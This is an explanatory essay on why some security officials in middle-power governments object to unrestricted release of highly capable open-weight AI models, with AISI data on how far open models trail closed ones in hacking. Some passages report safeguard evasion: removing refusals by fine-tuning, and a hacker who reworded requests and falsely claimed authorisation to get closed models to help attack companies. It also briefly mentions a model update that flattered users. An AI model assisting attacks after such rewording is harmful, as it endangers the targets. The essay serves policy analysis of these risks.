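# Security and Safety Objections to Unrestricted Open AI Release Inside Middle-Power Governments

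## What open release means, and who in government objects to it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most middle-power governments, which have some influence over AI but do not lead it as the United States and China do, favour such models. Some of their officials and advisers, working in AI safety institutes, cyber and intelligence agencies, defence and biosecurity, have warned about unrestricted open release, which means putting a model's weights on the internet with no check on who takes them and no way to get them back. These officials and advisers are worried only about highly capable models, and few of them oppose open AI as such.

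### Weights, services and copies

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns a question into an answer through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, and training sets them through many small adjustments. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without having paid for the training.

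The computing power needed to run an open-weight model varies widely. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some fit on a personal device while others need specialised hardware. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were about 400 times the size of others. The official warnings concern the larger, more capable models.

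The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. People use the model through an app, or their software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). Because all the traffic passes through its servers, the developer can watch for abuse, filter requests and replies, ban a user, fix a safeguard that someone has broken, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, points out in its July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open release gives up these options permanently.

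A local copy runs on the user's own machine, where the developer cannot monitor it. Any filter that comes with it is a separate program, which the user can switch off. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is encoded in the weights, but the user can remove it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Local copies also appeal to honest users, because no data goes back to the developer and the developer cannot alter or retire a model that an organisation relies on.

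Between the two extremes lie several intermediate steps. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven:

| Level of access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as the image generator Midjourney |
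| API access | Send requests from other software, as with Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model while it stays on the developer's servers, as with OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download and run the model, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Download the training materials too, under a licence that limits their use, as with BLOOM |
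| Fully open | Download everything and use it for any purpose |

Developers lose control of a model once people start downloading it, though they can still restrict who downloads it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses the term "non-gated" for a download open to anyone, which is the kind of release the objectors have in mind. Gating works only while every recipient keeps the files private, because a single recipient who reposts them makes the release unrestricted.

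*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined users will find the files elsewhere.

In software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. Most AI models called open source come without their training data or training code, and some have restrictive licences, so "open-weight" describes them better. Politicians tend to use "open source" for any openly released model.

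### Why middle powers favour open weights

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, describes middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. The UK, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India fit this description.

Independence is these governments' most pressing reason for liking open weights. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, less than two weeks after the company had announced access for institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the order. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment take the episode as a reminder of how much of the world depends on American decisions for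 the best AI. Such an order cannot switch off a copy already on a ministry's own servers. Ukraine's acting digital minister explained in a foreword for the Tony Blair Institute that the country chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model on grounds of sovereignty. Open-weight models can also cost less to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 on a closed Claude model, against an estimated $46 on the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Researchers want the weights because they cannot study a model's inner workings properly through a hosted service. Ministers also hope for more competition. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in the UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge and robotics partnership* (2026) that the best tools "won't be built behind closed doors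 by a handful of companies".

That announcement also shows that official enthusiasm for open source is only loosely related to the question of release. It offered computing time worth over £500,000 to people building public-service tools, and the winning projects included a tool for finding the nearest library or toilet and a program that identifies patients who have been missed on hospital waiting lists. It did not deal with publishing the weights of highly capable models. A minister can support open source in this sense without disagreeing with an official in the same department who worries about unrestricted release.

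Open weights also do not make a country self-sufficient. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. France has Mistral, which Fortune (2026) says markets itself explicitly as a non-American alternative, but few other middle powers have anything comparable. So an official in London or Canberra who objects to a release is usually objecting to a decision that a company in Beijing or Hangzhou will make. The objection can change what the official's own government funds, installs and prepares for, but it is much less likely to keep the weights off the internet.

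### The objecting bodies and their powers

None of the bodies that have raised concerns has its own legal power to stop a developer from publishing weights. They differ in what they know, whom they advise and what else they control.

AI safety institutes are government laboratories that test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The UK's AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is one of the largest. It had roughly 100 staff and £360 million of government money in May 2026, according to a New York Times report that ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. AISI works with companies to help governments understand the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers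 to improve model security*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists national security agencies and foreign counterparts as audiences for AISI's work.

AISI has no regulatory power. Companies voluntarily let it test their closed models, but do not tell it how they trained those models. It can test open-weight models without permission, but often too late to affect their release. In July 2026, AISI was waiting for the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to become public before running its standard cyber comparison, and public weights cannot be recalled.

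Cyber and intelligence agencies protect government networks, gather secret information about hostile states and criminals, and advise other organisations on defending themselves. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives this advice. Canada and Australia also have public-facing cyber centres inside their signals intelligence agencies. These centres write for ministers, departments, businesses and the operators of power grids or hospitals. The NCSC advises but does not regulate, so its influence over an AI model comes from what it tells organisations to install, avoid or prepare for. It also has close ties to AISI. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, and the two bodies have worked together on how to report flaws in AI safeguards. When both give the same warning about hacking,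 their judgements are therefore not wholly independent.

Defence ministries and their research laboratories equip and protect the armed forces, and they have reasons both to want open weights and to fear them. Open-weight models suit military work because they can run on an isolated network with no link to a foreign company. Ukraine's minister makes a related point in the same foreword, that people who use AI in defence need to be able to see inside it. But an adversary can download the same weights, and a licence does little to stop it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Defence scientists report to defence ministers, and in the UK they also work with AISI and the NCSC. A defence ministry has authority over what its own forces buy and run, but not over what a civilian company publishes.

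Biosecurity advisers are the most scattered of the objectors. They include scientists on government committees, public-health specialists, researchers at policy institutes and AISI's chemistry and biology team. They all aim to keep dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who would misuse them, and they advise parliaments as well as health, science and security departments. They have no authority over a model's release. Government controls in this field mostly apply to physical steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this screening among the ways to make a society more resilient to biological risks from AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels policy institute, would like specialist bodies to contribute their knowledge to the safety institutes' tests. It cites the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of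 Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers already assess how new technologies affect the chemical weapons treaty.

Any power over release lies elsewhere. The British government leaves AI to its existing regulators, who look at how people use it in particular settings. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no British framework aimed specifically at advanced open-weight models. France and Germany come under the European Union's AI Act, which covers both open and closed general-purpose models. A voluntary code under the Act advises developers to take basic safety measures before release. The EU's institutions supervise these models, not a national safety institute or security agency.

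### What dissent looks like

Officials seldom contradict their ministers in public, and British civil service rules discourage it. Dissent here therefore means a test result, threat assessment, guidance document or submission to a parliamentary committee that gives a reason against releasing highly capable models without restriction, whether or not its author asks for a change of policy. The posts AISI had listed on its website by October 2026 were mostly evaluations, testing tools, incident reports and joint statements with other governments. Judging by their titles and summaries, none opposes the government's support for open source.

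AISI would probably reject the word "dissent". It supports open models in general but sees a level of capability beyond which publishing the weights is dangerous. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) calls such systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". It also warns that open weights can spread harmful capabilities "rapidly and irreversibly", and the last item on its list of possible protections is to keep the weights of high-risk systems private. The institute also gives away much of its testing software, which Narayan (2026), in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, cited as part of the case for Britain as "the home of global open source AI talent".

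The public record is incomplete. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and intelligence agencies publish even less. Officials' silence is not good evidence of how worried they are, because they may be more worried in private than they appear, or they may have tested a model and found little to worry about.

A warning about AI is an objection to open release only if keeping the same model behind a hosted service would remove or reduce the danger. Many official warnings are about AI more generally. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including closed ones such as Claude and Google's Gemini, and its testers took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips. These results show that AI is capable and its safeguards are weak, however people access the model. The testers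 reported them to the companies, which could then try to fix the problem. AISI's July 2026 post on hacking does concern open release, because the lasting risk it describes comes from nobody being able to intervene once the weights are released.

News reports often conflate the danger of a model's abilities with the danger of releasing it openly. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* relayed AISI's view that open models could soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos. Those abilities were already alarming in a closed model, and open release would let people use them without Anthropic's controls. Warnings about Chinese AI require a similar distinction. The fear that an app sends its users' data to China applies to a hosted service. A local copy of the same model sends no data to the company that made it, although a user may still worry about flaws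 hidden in the weights.

Loss of control, the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's direction, belongs for now with the general warnings about AI. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.2, and the company has an interest in that conclusion.

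## The case against releasing highly capable models without restriction

The objectors' case lies scattered across AISI's posts, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the work of the Centre for Future Generations. Assembled, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with their copies.
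4. Some models have abilities that could cause severe harm in the wrong hands.
5. Therefore, above some level of ability, developers should delay publishing the weights, attach conditions or decide against it.

### Who holds each premise

Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues say in the Centre's report that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), four of whose authors work at AISI, illustrates the point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Flaws in open-weight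 models are also harder to repair, because developers who have built a model into their own products inherit its flaws and may never install the update.

AISI says people can remove a model's safeguards "quickly and cheaply". Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Criminals don't need the skill to do this themselves, because, as Tse and colleagues describe, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that have been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. According to Özcan and colleagues, a user who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards without noticing, and standard tests often miss the change.

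The premise that nobody can monitor released models matters to governments because most of their options depend on intervening through companies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies with platforms where someone can intervene. The premise is slightly too strong, though. Developers can embed a fingerprint in the weights that helps investigators trace an altered copy to its source, and they can watch for abuse of similar hosted models. Tse and colleagues consider these methods underdeveloped. The methods may reveal a kind of misuse, but they seldom lead to the person responsible. A lack of known disasters is therefore weak evidence of safety, as Özcan and colleagues argue. It is not evidence of danger either, so the case against unrestricted release has to rest on tests of what the models can do.

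Those tests bear on the fourth premise, which is the most disputed and the only one that depends on the particular model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That is weaker than a finding of danger, but the evidence on hacking is more direct. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.AI, can build complete cyber exploits by itself. They did this work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and stands to gain from alarm about open ones. But Z.AI's own description of the model also reported that its hacking abilities had grown faster than expected.

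The conclusion that release should be restricted has less support than the arguments for it. AISI lists staged release and non-release as options without specifying which models should qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, although it states that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including those present once someone removes the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a model without a safe form of release "must not be released at all".

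Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, accept much the same rule. They would publish models in a green zone, restrict or stage the release of models in a yellow zone, and suspend release in a red zone. Z.AI had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. It presented the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed hardening first. The weights appeared on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. Fasano and colleagues then found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. Developers and their critics can thus agree on delaying the release of a dangerous model but disagree about what has to change before it is released.

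### Marginal risk

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. Nobody can recall a published chemistry textbook, fit it with safeguards or monitor its readers, and some of its contents are dangerous. Publishing it is still reasonable, because the book does a lot of good and adds little to what a poisoner could learn elsewhere. The argument therefore needs a comparison, and the usual one is marginal risk:

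marginal risk = E(harm | release, A) − E(harm | no release, A)

E(harm) is the expected harm, the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. A stands for everything already available, such as other models, hacking tools and published knowledge. If a criminal could do the same damage with last year's models and a search engine, the two terms are almost equal and the marginal risk is close to zero. The second term also includes any harm from keeping the model closed, such as misuse of the hosted version. By this reasoning, a release makes sense when it adds more benefit than harm.

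*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023) called marginal risk "the critical question" and found little evidence about its size. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) examined several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research was too thin to say how much open models added to existing technology. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view that year. It saw no case yet for restricting open weights but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as they improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Both judgements predate models that can build cyber exploits unaided, so they are a poor guide to GLM-5.3, but the method behind them still applies.

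How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on what counts as already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already released, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten successive releases each add one unit of expected harm and that a government tolerates two units per release. Every release is acceptable when compared with its predecessor, yet after the tenth, society faces ten more units of expected harm than it did before the first. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario and argued that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level of total risk before comparing models.

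Testers also have to choose which version of a model to measure. AISI rates full-access audits, in which auditors can modify the model, as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, because attackers will be able to make the same changes. Tse and colleagues infer that open release becomes dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted service does. They think this level also depends on how well a society can withstand attacks, so it can rise as defences improve.

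### Why waiting has a value

A release can have a positive expected benefit and still be a mistake, because it cannot be undone.

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Each year that the weights are public brings benefits worth 10. There is an 80 per cent chance that criminals can do little with the model, and a 20 per cent chance that it enables attacks that do 40 worth of harm a year. The expected harm is 0.2 × 40 = 8 a year, which is less than the benefit. By the end of the first year, the developer will know whether the model enables such attacks.

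| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is harmless | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |

Publishing now has a value of 4, but waiting is worth twice as much, because the developer gives up one year's gain to avoid a second year of attacks if the model turns out to be dangerous. The last row shows that publishing at once would be the best choice if the developer could recall the weights, so waiting is better only because release is irreversible. Economists call the advantage of keeping such a decision open "option value."

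The advantage of waiting disappears if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Suppose that testing identifies a dangerous model with probability *q* and never mistakes a harmless one for a dangerous one. Waiting is then worth 8 − 6(1 − *q*), or 2 + 6*q*, because a dangerous model that slips through causes a net loss of 30 in the second year. That exceeds 4 only if the tests catch more than one dangerous model in three. Without useful testing, waiting is worth 2, and the developer gives up a year of benefits and gains nothing in return. Offering a hosted service raises the value of waiting, since users get some of the benefit during the wait.

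### The Centre for Future Generations' proposals

Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of release, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. Most models would stay open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights. They borrow this arrangement from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which vet applicants and require them to keep the data secure. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives them no access to the weights. If none of these arrangements made a model safe enough, the developer would not release it.

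Under the proposal, safety institutes would write the tests and set the thresholds. They would work with national security agencies so that classified knowledge could shape the tests, and would publish guidance without revealing it. Özcan and colleagues would like formal international standards eventually but expect them to arrive too slowly. They also want institutes in different countries to align their assessments.

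Özcan and colleagues want to stop each company from deciding for itself how to release its models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. At about the same time, DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which had few constraints and scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the comparison is better evidence of inconsistent practice than of danger.

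The scheme leaves others to work out the thresholds. A single leak would defeat its download tier, as with other gated downloads. Sandboxes avoid that risk but somewhat limit research that requires full control of the weights.

### Objections and replies

Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. Security teams can run a model on their own systems, adapt it and use it to find flaws or respond to a break-in without relying on a few companies. This objection leaves the first four premises intact, but it counts against the conclusion because it raises the benefit of release. The usual reply is that trusted defenders can have a model before everyone else. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived,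 according to Fasano and colleagues. The figure overstates the protection gained, because finding a flaw does not fix it. Defenders in a middle power also depend on a foreign company and its government for early access, as Washington's temporary ban on foreign access to Mythos showed. The reply is stronger in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

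Critics also point out that people misuse closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to attack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests, insisted the work was authorised and carried on. Skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). This evidence weakens premises 2 and 3, on safeguards and monitoring, which count against open release only if closed models do better.

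The objectors can reply that a company can learn from such failures and close the account, and that the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3 did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models. However, Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and the hacker's success shows how differently safeguards can perform outside a test. Uren's explanation is that nobody can tell authorised security testing from crime without knowing the user's intent. If that is right, checking customers' identities and purposes would help more than better filters, and a developer can enforce such checks only while it controls access. Companies that do not make these checks give up much of the advantage that the objectors attribute to closed models, at least for routine hacking.

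Another worry is that keeping the best models closed would concentrate power in a few companies and their home governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* credits open weights with distributing power and reducing single points of failure, but also warns of misuse that nobody can monitor. Concentrated control is a harm that belongs in the second term of the marginal-risk formula, though it does not make any of the first four premises false. Theft belongs there too, because a thief could strip a stolen model of its safeguards while honest users still had only the hosted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers' security may not stop the most capable attackers, although it identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

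The objectors answer that they would restrict only the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues admit that this could eventually leave most of the world without access to the strongest systems, but think it might still be the safest course, especially if governments, safety institutions and experts in many countries agreed to it. In 2025 they found no international consensus on governing open-weight models. Until one exists, restriction leaves the decision with the companies whose power worries the critics, and the objectors have no full answer to that.

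Developers often argue that releasing another model changes nothing because comparable ones are already available. This challenges premise 4 by accepting that the ability may be dangerous but denying that the release adds to the danger. The argument is sound for models well behind the leaders, and Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for those. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks compare their own risks with those of competitors' models. The paper also explains why the argument is less reliable as a general rule. A company can seldom measure a rival's model or its protections accurately. Accidents increase with the number of users even if every model is equally risky, and a criminal may combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues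 doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of ability also cannot use the argument, because any comparable models are still closed. AISI's measurements suggest that closed models keep such a lead for months, at least in hacking.

One middle power's restraint may make little difference when most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Uren regards keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing their systems. Someone can accept all four premises and still agree with Uren and reject the conclusion, because a government cannot bring about a delay if it has no authority over the developer. France is a partial exception because Mistral is based there.

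Suppose, in the two-year example, that a foreign company will publish an equivalent model at the start of the second year whatever the domestic developer does. The second year's benefits and harms will then occur anyway, so waiting gives up the first year's net gain of 2. It is worthwhile only if defenders use the extra time to cut the second year's expected harm from 8 to below 6. The reason to delay is then to prepare for the model, because learning that it is dangerous can no longer keep it off the internet. AISI takes a similar view of hacking. Clark quotes its warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

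Preparation may not work either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that measures to make societies more resilient to AI risks work, and governments have spent little on them so far. AISI's seed grants for protecting societal systems totalled at most £4 million. Joint restraint is another possibility, and the *Singapore Consensus* calls open-weight risk an area of mutual interest because the models spread across borders. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks for its own reasons, and a middle power has few ways to make the next delay longer.

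## How far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability

Holding back a model gives defenders time only if open-weight models take a while to catch up. For hacking, AISI measures this capability gap as the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. In July 2026 it put the gap at 4 to 7 months. In December it judged that the gap had broadly held, although open models had become better at hacking since July.

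### How AISI turns test scores into months

AISI uses two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each call for a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a piece of software does without seeing its source code, or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of them in July, at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Experience a person would usually need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cyber security | 18 |
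| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long it can work. AISI then averages the success rates. Its full set has 96 tasks, but it used only these 70 to compare new models with older ones.

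The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and records the average number of steps completed.

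To get a lag in months, AISI looks for an earlier closed model that did about as well and compares the release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches

In June 2026, for example, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag is four months.

Open models can fall further behind closed ones in ability even if they stay the same number of months behind. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need. If this length doubles every *D* months, a closed model that is *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the doubling time at roughly eight months. At that rate, a six-month lead means tasks about 1.7 times as long. By May 2026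 AISI was reporting that the length doubled "every few months" and that the pace had quickened. If doubling takes three months, the same lead means tasks four times as long.

The lag also applies only to the day the open model comes out. Closed models keep improving after that, so the gap widens until the next strong open release.

### The July 2026 results

In June 2026 MLex reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had warned that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders. AISI published its measurements the following month. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it considered most likely to lead in hacking when they came out.

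| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI gives no figure for the last row, but one can infer a lag of more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, and V4-Pro fits it only on the narrow tasks.

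GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed counterparts at all four levels of difficulty, so its average does not come from doing well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones. On The Last Ones, it progressed much as Opus 4.6 did until step 11, then stalled.

AISI compares these lags with the 6 to 10 months it found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That earlier range comes from internal evaluations, so outsiders have less evidence for judging how much the gap has narrowed.

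The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, had already found a similar gap in general ability using other organisations' data. Open models were about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They were up to eight months behind on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers outside the leading group may tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. The July hacking results also show a shorter lag on narrow tasks than on a long attack. AISI's hacking tasks are not a mainstream benchmark that developers would tune for, so the second explanation is somewhat more likely, at least for hacking.

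The open models were cheaper on the narrow tasks as well as on long attacks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

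Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. During that interval, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them in August.

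Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built around a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for how far it gets towards a working exploit. The most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, would let an attacker take over the target.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
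|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Browser-engine tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model the institutes had tested, but they placed it "significantly below" the best closed ones. Shen (2026) also emphasized this gap in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Earlier Chinese models had also trailed American ones on most cyber benchmarks in CAISI's tests.

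The institutes did not convert the scores into months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described the scores as fitting the pattern of a 4 to 7 month lag, but other readings are possible. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April, which would put the lag at only three months. That comparison understates the gap, because the best closed models finished the range in six or seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

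The average of 17 steps can also be misleading. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

An unreliable attacker can still be dangerous if it can try many times. If each run succeeded one time in ten, independently of the others, ten runs would produce at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert somebody, and The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms.

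Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to compare the models' full abilities. Customers of the American companies would face those safeguards, whereas anyone using Kimi K3 would get roughly what the testers got. The gap in hacking ability that criminals can readily use is therefore smaller than the gap in the scores.

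Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, might explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the outputs Moonshot could collect would contain little about hacking. This explanation depends on Kratsios's allegation. If the explanation is correct, filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones, and open models should continue to trail by longer in hacking than in general ability.

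Moonshot's next model makes a lasting weakness in hacking look less likely. The company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

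AISI nevertheless found that the new model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, as it reported on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and represented the best closed models of that month. The lag is therefore about four months to the launch of Moonshot's hosted service, or five to the release of the weights. The later date matters more here, because Moonshot kept control of the model until it released the weights.

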